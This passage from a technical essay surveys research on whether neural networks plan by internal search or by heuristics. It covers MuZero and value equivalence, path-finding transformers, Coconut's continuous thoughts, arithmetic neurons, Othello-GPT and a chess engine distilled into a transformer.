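Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what a model like MuZero's may get wrong. It starts from a basic step in planning, the Bellman update, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = expected value of [r + γ · v(s′)]

Here π is the policy that picks the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and v is a function that scores states. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and scoring functions if they produce the same updates for every combination of policy and scoring function in that set.

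A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what happens next. In the building, a model might predict that the agent enters room B at the wrong cell. If every scoring function in the set gives all the cells of B the same score, this mistake doesn't change the expected score. The model could also safely ignore a lamp flickering at random in each room, as long as neither the policies nor the scores depended on the lamps.

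The more policies and scoring functions a model has to be right for, the less it can vary. With 100 cells and four directions, a complete transition model has 39,600 free numbers. If it only has to be right for four independent policies and ten independent scoring functions, a result proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that the acceptable models form a family with at most 36,000 free dimensions. That bound still allows a huge variety of wrong models. With four independent policies and 100 independent scoring functions, only the true model would be acceptable.

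They also prove that accurate prediction can be the wrong target for a small model. Among models of limited size, the one that best predicts the next state may not be value equivalent, even if another model of the same size is. A small network that uses its capacity to predict the flickering lamps might have none left for the key. This strengthens the informal argument for compressed search, although it concerns what a planner can drop without harming its plans and doesn't show that training will drop it.

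*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) connects the principle to the table of abstractions by observing that a model with the right long-run values for a set of policies corresponds to the type that preserves the value of every action under those policies. It credits *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) with showing that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is never smaller than the model's error in those long-run values. If training could bring that loss to zero, the model would be value equivalent.

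*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss and others in the same family don't always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections. Researchers are still working out when MuZero-style learning can be guaranteed to succeed. For example, *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies it in linear control systems, which are simple enough for proofs.

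### What the hidden states contain

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five-in-a-row) and three Atari games. Each agent had an additional network, a decoder, trained to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state.

In Go, the decoder placed the stones accurately for positions like those in recent training. The decoded boards stayed clear after a few applications of g but were blurry after 20. The decoder did worse on Atari. In Ms. Pacman, the ghosts were blurry even before any look-ahead, and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoder failed to recover the ball.

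The clear Go boards are weak evidence that an ordinary MuZero stores whole boards, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, which trains the hidden state to keep whatever the decoder needs. Adding the decoder made little difference to playing strength overall, so an agent can play well with hidden states that keep the board.

The decoder didn't draw the ball in Breakout, but the agent still averaged about 359 points, which seems impossible without information about the ball. The hidden state probably contained that information in a form the decoder couldn't draw, perhaps because the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the decoder's score. A network may therefore still have the facts it needs even when a decoder can't recover the literal state.

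In one Gomoku search tree, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row as well. The decoded board became blurry, as it did for other impossible positions, but the value still showed a win for Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The hidden state kept the result but lost the details of the board, which value equivalence allows. The values stayed accurate partly because MuZero learns during training to treat a finished game as a state that never changes.

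### Where the learned model fails

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the real environment gave.

The errors were close to zero for short sequences chosen by the agent's own policy. They grew with sequence length, even within the 5 or 10 steps the models were trained on, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that produced their training data. He and colleagues also measured the errors for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks. The errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

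This matters for search because search is supposed to find good actions that the agent would not otherwise have chosen. To test the model on its own, researchers gave every action the same prior probability instead of using the network's preferences P in the search formula, and replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true environment.

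Restoring the network's preferences helped. With enough rounds of search, the agent then did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. The preferences save time by pointing to promising actions, and they keep the search among familiar actions, for which the model is accurate. He and colleagues suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the richer way the model lets it represent values and policies, and that planning adds less than one might expect.

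That suspicion fits some games better than others. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it matched a search that used a perfect simulator. Across the Atari games, play stopped improving much after about 100 rounds of search. Guei and colleagues found a similar split with their smaller networks. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of rounds.

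They attribute the success in Go partly to averaging. The search scores a move by the mean of many values, some too high and some too low. In Go, the error in the mean was much smaller than the error in single values deep in the tree. If errors are random and centred on zero, enough search will still find the best move.

A search over compressed states can tolerate a lot of noise in the representation, because averaging over many visits reduces random errors. But averaging can't correct an error that is in the same direction every time, so the compressed state must reliably keep the information the plan needs. For example, if it leaves out whether the agent has the key to a locked door, the model would predict on every visit that the door might open, and a thousand visits would only make the planner more confident in that prediction.

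### What the designers supplied

MuZero's designers wrote the tree search themselves, including the formula for choosing branches and the procedure for averaging values. MuZero learned the hidden states and the three functions in training. It therefore shows that search over learned states can work, but it is not evidence that a network would develop such a search on its own.

MuZero also compresses only part of the problem. Each application of g corresponds to one real move, so the search still goes through a game one move at a time. In the four-room building, the abstraction also shortened the plan from twelve steps to two. Kees and janus's proposal goes further than MuZero in this respect, because its candidates could be threats, constraints or partial plans that don't correspond to any single move.

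MuZero also played Atari games well with only one round of search, which amounts to playing the move its policy network prefers. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training this network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". As with Leela's policy network, it may have learned either to search or to use heuristics.

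## The case for search over literal states

The compressed view rests partly on the claim that a forward pass is too short to list and score literal states, but whether that is true depends on how many states there are. In a route-finding problem with 16 or 40 places, a network could represent every place, and training might give it a textbook search procedure. Researchers test this by giving transformers graphs, which are sets of points (called vertices or nodes) joined by one-way connections (called edges). The literal state is the vertex a traveller has reached, and the input lists every allowed move. Researchers know which vertices a correct search would visit, so they know what to look for in the activations.

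### Climbing from the goal to the root

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small transformer, with six layers and one attention head per layer, to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 nodes. Every node except the root had exactly one parent, and no node had more than two children. The input listed the edges in random order, then a goal at the tip of one branch, then the root. The network had to output the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

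The hard part is choosing at a fork, because only edges further down show which child leads to the goal. Each node has one parent, so working upward from the goal involves no choice, and the network learned to work in that direction.

Suppose the path is 3 → 7 → 12 → 5, with 5 as the goal. Layer 1 copies each edge's starting node to the position of its ending node. It also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network produces its answer. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends at 5 and copies its start, 12, to the last position. Layer 3 does the same for 12 and gets 7, and layer 4 gets 3. The path starts at 3, so the next node is 7. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Six layers allow at most five steps up the tree.

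Probes support the account of layer 1. After that layer, a probe could identify an edge from the activations at its end node with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before it. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it as described, the researchers applied causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from a different input that should make no difference if the account is correct. Layer 3, for example, should write only the node two steps above the goal. They therefore took pairs of trees that shared that node and moved the layer's attention output from one run to the other. They scored the result as

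performance kept = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the prediction error after the swap, for uniform guessing, and for the intact network. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

When a path is too long for plain backward chaining, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the results at positions whose own content isn't needed, such as commas. If one position holds the sub-path A → E → B and the last position holds B → C → G, the network can join them at B and trace the path from G back to A. A probe recovered the stored sub-paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing them with activations from another tree made no difference for paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but it substantially changed the predictions for longer paths, which backward chaining alone can't complete.

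The network's last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children and lower the scores of dead ends, which gives it a good guess when the goal is too far away to trace. So even this network, trained only on path-finding, mixes its algorithm with a heuristic. The detailed analysis covered only inputs that list edges from the tips of the tree upwards, although the training inputs were shuffled.

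Backward chaining in a tree is better described as look-ahead than as search, because there is only one path to follow. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees largely remove the need for search. The parallel sub-paths are closer to search, because the network builds several before determining which ones will connect to the goal. Graphs whose routes fork and rejoin are a better test of search than trees.

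### Merging what each vertex can reach

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used graphs of this kind, with up to 41 vertices and no loops. Given a graph, a start and a goal, a six-layer transformer had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal.

The network's performance depended heavily on its training graphs. Randomly generated graphs rarely require searching more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them failed on longer searches. The researchers then built a balanced set, in which simple heuristics didn't help and short and long searches were equally common. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on every test. When they limited training to searches of up to 12 steps, the network could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

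They proposed that the network stores, at each vertex's position in the input, the set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention copies in the set belonging to a vertex at the far edge of the current set, and the network combines the two. On a path of eight vertices, 1 → 2 → … → 8, this works as follows:

| After layer | Set stored at 1 | Set stored at 3 | Set stored at 5 |
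|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

After layer 1, each vertex stores only its neighbour. In layer 2, vertex 1 merges in the set stored at vertex 2, which adds vertex 3. In layer 3, it merges in the set stored at 3, which adds 4 and 5, and in layer 4 the set stored at 5 adds 6, 7 and 8. Each merge joins two stretches of equal length end to end, so L layers can cover 2^(L−1) steps. Backward chaining gains only one step per layer and would need eight layers to get from 8 back to 1.

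The doubling works only because every vertex keeps its own set, including vertices that turn out to be irrelevant. This would be wasteful in a program that handles one vertex at a time, but a transformer updates all positions at once. The procedure also fits the definition of search. At a fork, the candidates are the possible next vertices, and the procedure evaluates a candidate by checking whether its set contains the goal.

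The researchers checked whether trained networks do this by altering attention links one at a time on 2,000 test graphs to find those that affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to see what information each link depended on. They counted a graph as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every vertex on the correct path to the output. Merging explained almost all the graphs in the trained networks, but the analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network of the same design. Many merges used smaller sets than the largest available, so the networks fell short of full doubling. Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the networks having more layers than the task required, and allow that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside the merging.

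Ma and Sojoudi prove that the exponential growth is possible in principle. They construct a transformer with k layers that can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which gives 9 steps for six layers and 4,097 for fifteen, the depth of Leela's policy network. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Their proof about training covers only a two-layer model that writes out its search step by step, and the proof takes the first layer as given.

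Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as that size increased. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out a depth-first search one step at a time made the task easier, but large graphs were still difficult. The obstacle is probably learning the algorithm rather than fitting it into the layers. These networks were very small, however, and the researchers say that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy graphs, might do better.

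### A whole frontier in one vector

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a model that spreads its reasoning over several forward passes without writing any text in between. An ordinary language model turns its final activations into a word, which becomes part of the next input, whereas Coconut feeds the activations back in directly as a "continuous thought". Training begins with written reasoning steps and replaces them with continuous thoughts, starting from the first.

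Hao and colleagues tested continuous thoughts on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that describe a graph in sentences such as "Every dax is a wug" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. A version of GPT-2 trained to reason in continuous thoughts instead of written steps scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for one that wrote out its reasoning. A written step commits the model to one branch, but Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can hold several at once, which would make the process resemble breadth-first search.

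The evidence comes from making the model switch back to text partway through. In one puzzle, after a single thought, the model gave the most likely of four next steps a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a step that followed from one of the other three, so it had evidently not committed to the step it first rated most likely. But language models always spread probability over possible next words, and 0.33 could reflect uncertainty about a single answer as easily as four routes explored in parallel.

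Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed how such a search could work. They give each vertex v its own vector u_v, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over the vertices v in V_c

where V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the root and |V_c| is its size. Suppose the root r leads to a and b, a leads to c, and b leads to d. The first thought is (u_r + u_a + u_b)/√3, and the second is (u_r + u_a + u_b + u_c + u_d)/√5. The inner product of a thought with u_c measures how much of c it contains. This is 0 for the first thought and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the second. For a vertex that r can't reach, it stays at 0.

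Two layers are enough to produce each new thought. Layer 1 brings both ends of each edge together in one place, much as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. In layer 2, the thought attends to each edge that starts at a vertex it contains and adds the vertex at the other end. A filter then removes small stray values and makes the weights equal again. To answer the question, the model compares the last thought with the two candidate vertices. Only the root has a stored set, so the search advances one step per thought and would need seven thoughts to cross the eight-vertex path.

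A two-layer model trained from scratch learned something close to this construction. It solved nearly all of a simplified set of ProsQA puzzles, while a twelve-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. At the second step, edges from reachable vertices received an average attention score of 0.71, compared with 0.03 for other edges. The thoughts also gave more weight to the newest vertices and the correct path, whereas the construction mixes vertices evenly.

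The other branches are surprising because training had shown the model only one correct path per puzzle. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, offers an explanation. In a simplified model, training strengthens the tendency to follow matching edges only up to a limit, so no single route crowds out the others. The model only has to find the vertices one step beyond those it already holds, without working out the whole route in advance.

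### Whether the thoughts do the searching

If the thoughts carry out the search, removing them should ruin the answers. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) both tested this on ProsQA puzzles.

| Model | Source | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2, then Coconut training | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 99.0% | 99.0% |
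| Pretrained GPT-2, then Coconut training | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| The same, with fixed placeholders instead of thoughts | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Two layers, trained from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve layers, trained from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models relied little on their thoughts. Hao and colleagues' results had already suggested this. Accuracy was 96.6% when they replaced the thoughts with placeholders but kept the gradual training schedule, and 76.1% when they kept the thoughts but dropped the schedule. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained single models that could answer either directly or after continuous thoughts. With training data matched, Coconut's thoughts gave no advantage on ProsQA.

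The patterns that suggested breadth-first search are also poor evidence for it. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the model with fixed placeholders, which cannot feed its activations back. They also found that nearly all the probability on the frontier belonged to vertices that led to the answer, whereas a model exploring in parallel should give some probability to wrong branches too. When they copied activations from a run on the original puzzle into a run on a different one, copying those at the positions of the puzzle text recovered much of the original answer, while copying the thoughts recovered none of it.

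In the models trained from scratch, by contrast, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the thoughts gave weight to both the correct next vertex and wrong neighbours, and that accuracy fell to 13.8% without the thoughts. That drop may overstate how much searching the thoughts did. Guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%, so the lower score suggests that removing the thoughts also disrupted the way the model gives answers.

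On arithmetic, thoughts matter even in pretrained models. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. However, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning breaks down whenever it runs fewer thoughts than usual, so disruption may explain part of the drop here too. Researchers disagree about whether these thoughts hold several solutions at once. Aswal and colleagues saw little sign that they do, while *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports evidence of several solution chains at once in a model trained by another method.

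None of this rules out search in the pretrained models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the search could take place while the model reads the puzzle. ProsQA puzzles need at most six steps, and GPT-2 has twelve layers, so even backward chaining at one step per layer would fit. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer dominated from the first thought, which they call a shortcut. This shortcut bypasses the thoughts, but nobody has shown whether the first pass reaches the answer by search or by a heuristic.

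### Many states in one vector

The superposed frontier in Zhu and colleagues' construction keeps every vertex distinct, so it isn't a compressed state even though one vector stands for many vertices. An inner product shows whether any given vertex is in the set, and no two sets share a vector. The vector doesn't record the route, so it can't show whether the search reached a vertex through a or through b. The sets in path merging and the sub-paths in backward chaining are groups of states and partial plans, but they also keep every literal state distinct.

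To keep states separate, the construction needs three blocks of numbers, each with at least one number per token. A vocabulary of 40 tokens therefore takes at least 120 numbers, plus some for position, though a trained network could pack them somewhat more tightly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that models trained from scratch with 64 or fewer numbers per position never scored above about 68%, even with twelve layers. This fits the idea that the vertices need separate storage. However, a twelve-layer model with 320 numbers per position reached only 72.4%, so lack of room does not fully explain the low scores.

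Adding vectors is safe here because each vertex is a single token with its own direction. Most states have parts. In the building with the locked door, a network might code a state as a vector for the room plus a vector for whether the agent has the key. Superposing "in A with the key" and "in B without it" gives

(A + key) + (B + no key) = (A + no key) + (B + key)

and the right-hand side is the superposition of "in A without the key" and "in B with it". The combined vector no longer shows whether the agent in B can open the door. A network could avoid the confusion by giving each combination its own direction, but the number of combinations multiplies with every added part, and for whole chess positions it is far too large. On a rich task, a superposed frontier would therefore have to contain few states or lose some of the distinctions between them, and in the latter case it would become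 a compressed representation after all. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves suspect that useful parallel exploration would have to superpose whole strategies rather than individual tokens.

### From toy graphs to chessboards

Path-finding transformers show that ordinary training can produce search over literal states inside a forward pass. How often this happens elsewhere depends partly on the training data. Saparov and colleagues had to design their graphs so that heuristics would fail, whereas chess games are full of regularities that a heuristic can exploit.

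Unlike chess, the toy graphs also come with an input that names every state and move, so the network needs no transition model of its own. They also supply a known goal, which backward chaining needs as a starting point. Chess doesn't supply one, but Sokoban does, and Bush and colleagues' agent plans backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes.

Path merging also stores each state's set at that state's own position in the input. Leela's policy network has a position for each square but none for each future board, so it can't merge sets of boards in this way. The algorithm would fit much better if the vertices were squares and the edges were the moves of a single piece. A network could then work out in a few layers which squares a rook can reach and in how many moves. That would be recognisable graph search, but a rook's square is only one part of a chess position. A search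 that handles the parts separately runs over a compressed representation.

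## The case that networks use heuristics

A network might also play well without searching, provided that a search supplied its training data. On this view, training turns the results of that search into many local rules, each of which raises or lowers the scores of certain moves when some pattern is on the board. For the knight sacrifice on g6, one rule might favour knight moves next to a hemmed-in king, and another might raise the sacrifice's score when a rook can reach the king's file. Enough rules like these could rank the sacrifice first, even though nothing in the network represents the pawn capture or the mate.

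In what researchers call amortised planning, a network learns from search once, during training, and uses the result for every later move. Leela's policy network, which learned to match a tree search's visit counts, is an obvious candidate. The learned rules can be more general than memorised positions. A rule about hemmed-in kings also applies to new boards, and a single rule could even cover a pattern several moves long.

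### What the architecture makes difficult

*Searching for Search* gives the main architectural reasons to doubt that transformers search: a forward pass has limited computation, a fixed number of serial steps and no loop. Each reason has at least a partial reply.

A search over better units needs much less computation. For example, a network could plausibly evaluate the 16 plans that recoding left in the two-box puzzle. But anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal to the case for heuristics, because something has to produce the short list of plans, and in a trained network that is probably a set of heuristics.

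Parallel computation partly gets around the limit on serial steps, as in the path-finding networks that merged sets of vertices. A chess network could similarly evaluate several replies at once, but it would still normally have to work back from the end of a line to its first move one step at a time.

Without a loop, a network must learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each depth at which a search uses it. If evaluating a position takes three layers, a fifteen-layer network could evaluate five positions in sequence, but training would have to discover the evaluator five times. A transformer applies the same weights at every place in its input, so one copy of the evaluator could handle many candidates if the network laid them out side by side. Recurrent networks, like the one in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, avoid this duplication altogether.

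These limits leave room for a short search. Whether training settles for rules instead is a question about the trained networks themselves.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

The most detailed evidence of such rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers that each model reads and writes as single units of text, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

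Activation patching showed which parts of the model mattered. In Llama3-8B, the model described most fully, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the input. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position build up the answer. A neuron is a unit within a layer that becomes active when its input matches a learned pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to the activations. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

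To a first approximation, the score of a possible answer r is a sum over these neurons:

score(r) ≈ Σ aₙ · wₙ(r)

Here aₙ is how active neuron n is and wₙ(r) is how strongly it promotes r. For "226 − 68", one real neuron promotes all answers between 150 and 180. Suppose that another promotes answers ending in 8, and a third promotes answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, is the only one that all three promote, so it ranks highest even though no single neuron does the exact subtraction.

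Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule, such as those based on ranges, remainders or digit patterns, and checked which inputs activated each neuron most. They matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type. They then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts that fitted the rule, and by less on other prompts. The model kept much of its accuracy because several kinds of rule support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt's own rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, more exact method.

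The model's mistakes also look like those of a collection of rules. Prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer a little less support in total. A procedure like column subtraction would not be expected to fail in this way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent a number a as a helix:

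helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C maps these nine quantities into the model's activations. Each period T works like a dial, and the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, each unit is 36°. The number 6 is at 216° and 7 is at 252°, which add up to 468°, or one full turn plus 108°. On this dial, 108° is the position of 3, the last digit of 13.

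Removing the helix hurt performance on addition about as much as removing all the activations at that point. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that this method may be one of several working together.

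The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 can be described either as a remainder rule or as a reading from the dial. The dispute is mostly about whether the neurons are organised together into an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar split in the wider literature, between heuristics and structured mechanisms that handle digits separately.

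Newer evidence shows that the rules are at least not tied to one way of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that the models use for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, so the result is better evidence that the formats share a final stage than that they share a calculation.

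This work shows that training can leave a network with hundreds of overlapping rules even when a short, exact procedure exists. It doesn't bear directly on search, because adding two numbers by turning dials isn't search either.

### Local rules on the Othello board

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on random legal games of Othello to predict which moves are legal next. In Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of their own already on the board, and the trapped pieces change colour. The network receives only the list of moves, so it has to work out the board position first. A simple program would replay the game in order, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, too few to replay a long game at one move per layer.

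OthelloGPT seems to apply rough rules in its early layers and correct their errors later. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes a rule in the first layers that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 isn't the opponent's piece, and later layers then correct the error.

Once the network has represented the board, other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 identified 75.2% of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move it corresponds to by only 1.5% on average, and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The researchers' best guess was that the whole network is a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm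 running alongside them.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. More than half of that layer remains unexplained, and Singh and colleagues suspect that much of it works in a more distributed way.

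A list of local rules can still implement an algorithm. One reader of the 2024 report pointed out that a program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If the checks all run at once, as they would in a transformer, they no longer have an order. The reader suggested asking whether the rules have a short common description. In Othello they do, since one sentence defines a legal move, but that doesn't show that the network has anything corresponding to that sentence.

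In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such an underlying structure by testing how trained networks learn new tasks. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and fitted a formula to its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law.

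Their Othello networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When one had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves. This grouping is a state abstraction that keeps only what the original task needed. The test is indirect because it involves further training, which changes the network. Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with over 99% accuracy, so a network may contain this information without it affecting how the network learns a new task.

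Othello-GPT is also a poor test of whether networks search, and chess is a fairer one. Othello-GPT learned from random games, and whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so looking ahead would not help it predict moves.

### Copying a search engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distill a chess engine's search into a transformer. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a small program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

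| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 rounds of tree search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish at 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached 2,895 Elo in fast online games against people, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence is too weak for this label, because online blitz ratings run higher than ordinary tournament ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The network is still strong by any of these measures. Memorisation can't explain its strength, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

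A network that has not memorised its answers could still be using either rules or search. Training compares the network's outputs with Stockfish's scores, regardless of how the network computes them. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer contains an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, but their results show only that it approximates Stockfish's answers. As Shannon saw, a good enough evaluation of a position can replace search.

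Their other experiments are suggestive at best. They varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the parameter count the same, reasoning that a deeper network might carry out more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell back to 79.5% with thirty-two. That accuracy levelled off counts slightly against the idea that each extra layer adds a step of look-ahead. But the deeper networks were also narrower, and the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so the trend is hard to interpret.

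The large network also sometimes played indecisively in winning positions. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a route that took five, and nothing ensured that it would stay on that route at the next move. This looks like play without a plan, but a network that searched could have done the same, because the training data scored every forced mate at 100% and so didn't favor quicker ones.

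Training can improve a network's puzzle-solving while weakening its play. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on games against itself, without any tree search, and raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% with little change in playing strength. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at tactics but lost about 260 Elo. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, and the extra training recovered no solutions that it had given a probability below about 5%. The training mostly reordered moves already near the top. Either adjusting the weights of existing rules or correcting the last step of a search would have this effect.

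### Where rules end and search begins

Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* questions whether search and heuristics are distinct. It borrows a distinction from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. A selection process can produce many options, evaluate them and keep the best, while a control process produces only one. A thermostat is a controller because it turns the heating up or down by a fixed rule, but one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

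Search inside a network is also hard to distinguish from heuristics. A search of unlimited length doesn't fit into a forward pass, so a network could only approximate it, with one heuristic to propose options, another to score them and perhaps another to discard the worst. Hudson concludes that selection and control inside a network are both variations on a pile of heuristics.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess program lists every legal move, scores each one and picks the best. This could be called a search one move deep, but the program may not work out what follows any of the moves. It could score a knight sacrifice, for example, using a rule about knights and hemmed-in kings. Calling that a search would make the word nearly useless, because almost any system that chooses among options would qualify.

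If the network searches, the knight move's score depends on an intermediate result about the future, such as "the rook mates on h4", and the network finds such results for more than one candidate before it chooses a move. If it uses a rule, the score comes from features of the current board, with no such result to find or alter. Hudson therefore suggests looking for the substeps of a search, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options, because each is easier to define than search as a whole.

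Search and rules should also differ in how well they transfer to unfamiliar positions. A rule works where its pattern still predicts the right move, while a search can work as long as the network correctly represents how the pieces move and can identify a good result. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using a network like Ruoss and colleagues', trained to output Stockfish's preferred move. They excluded from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

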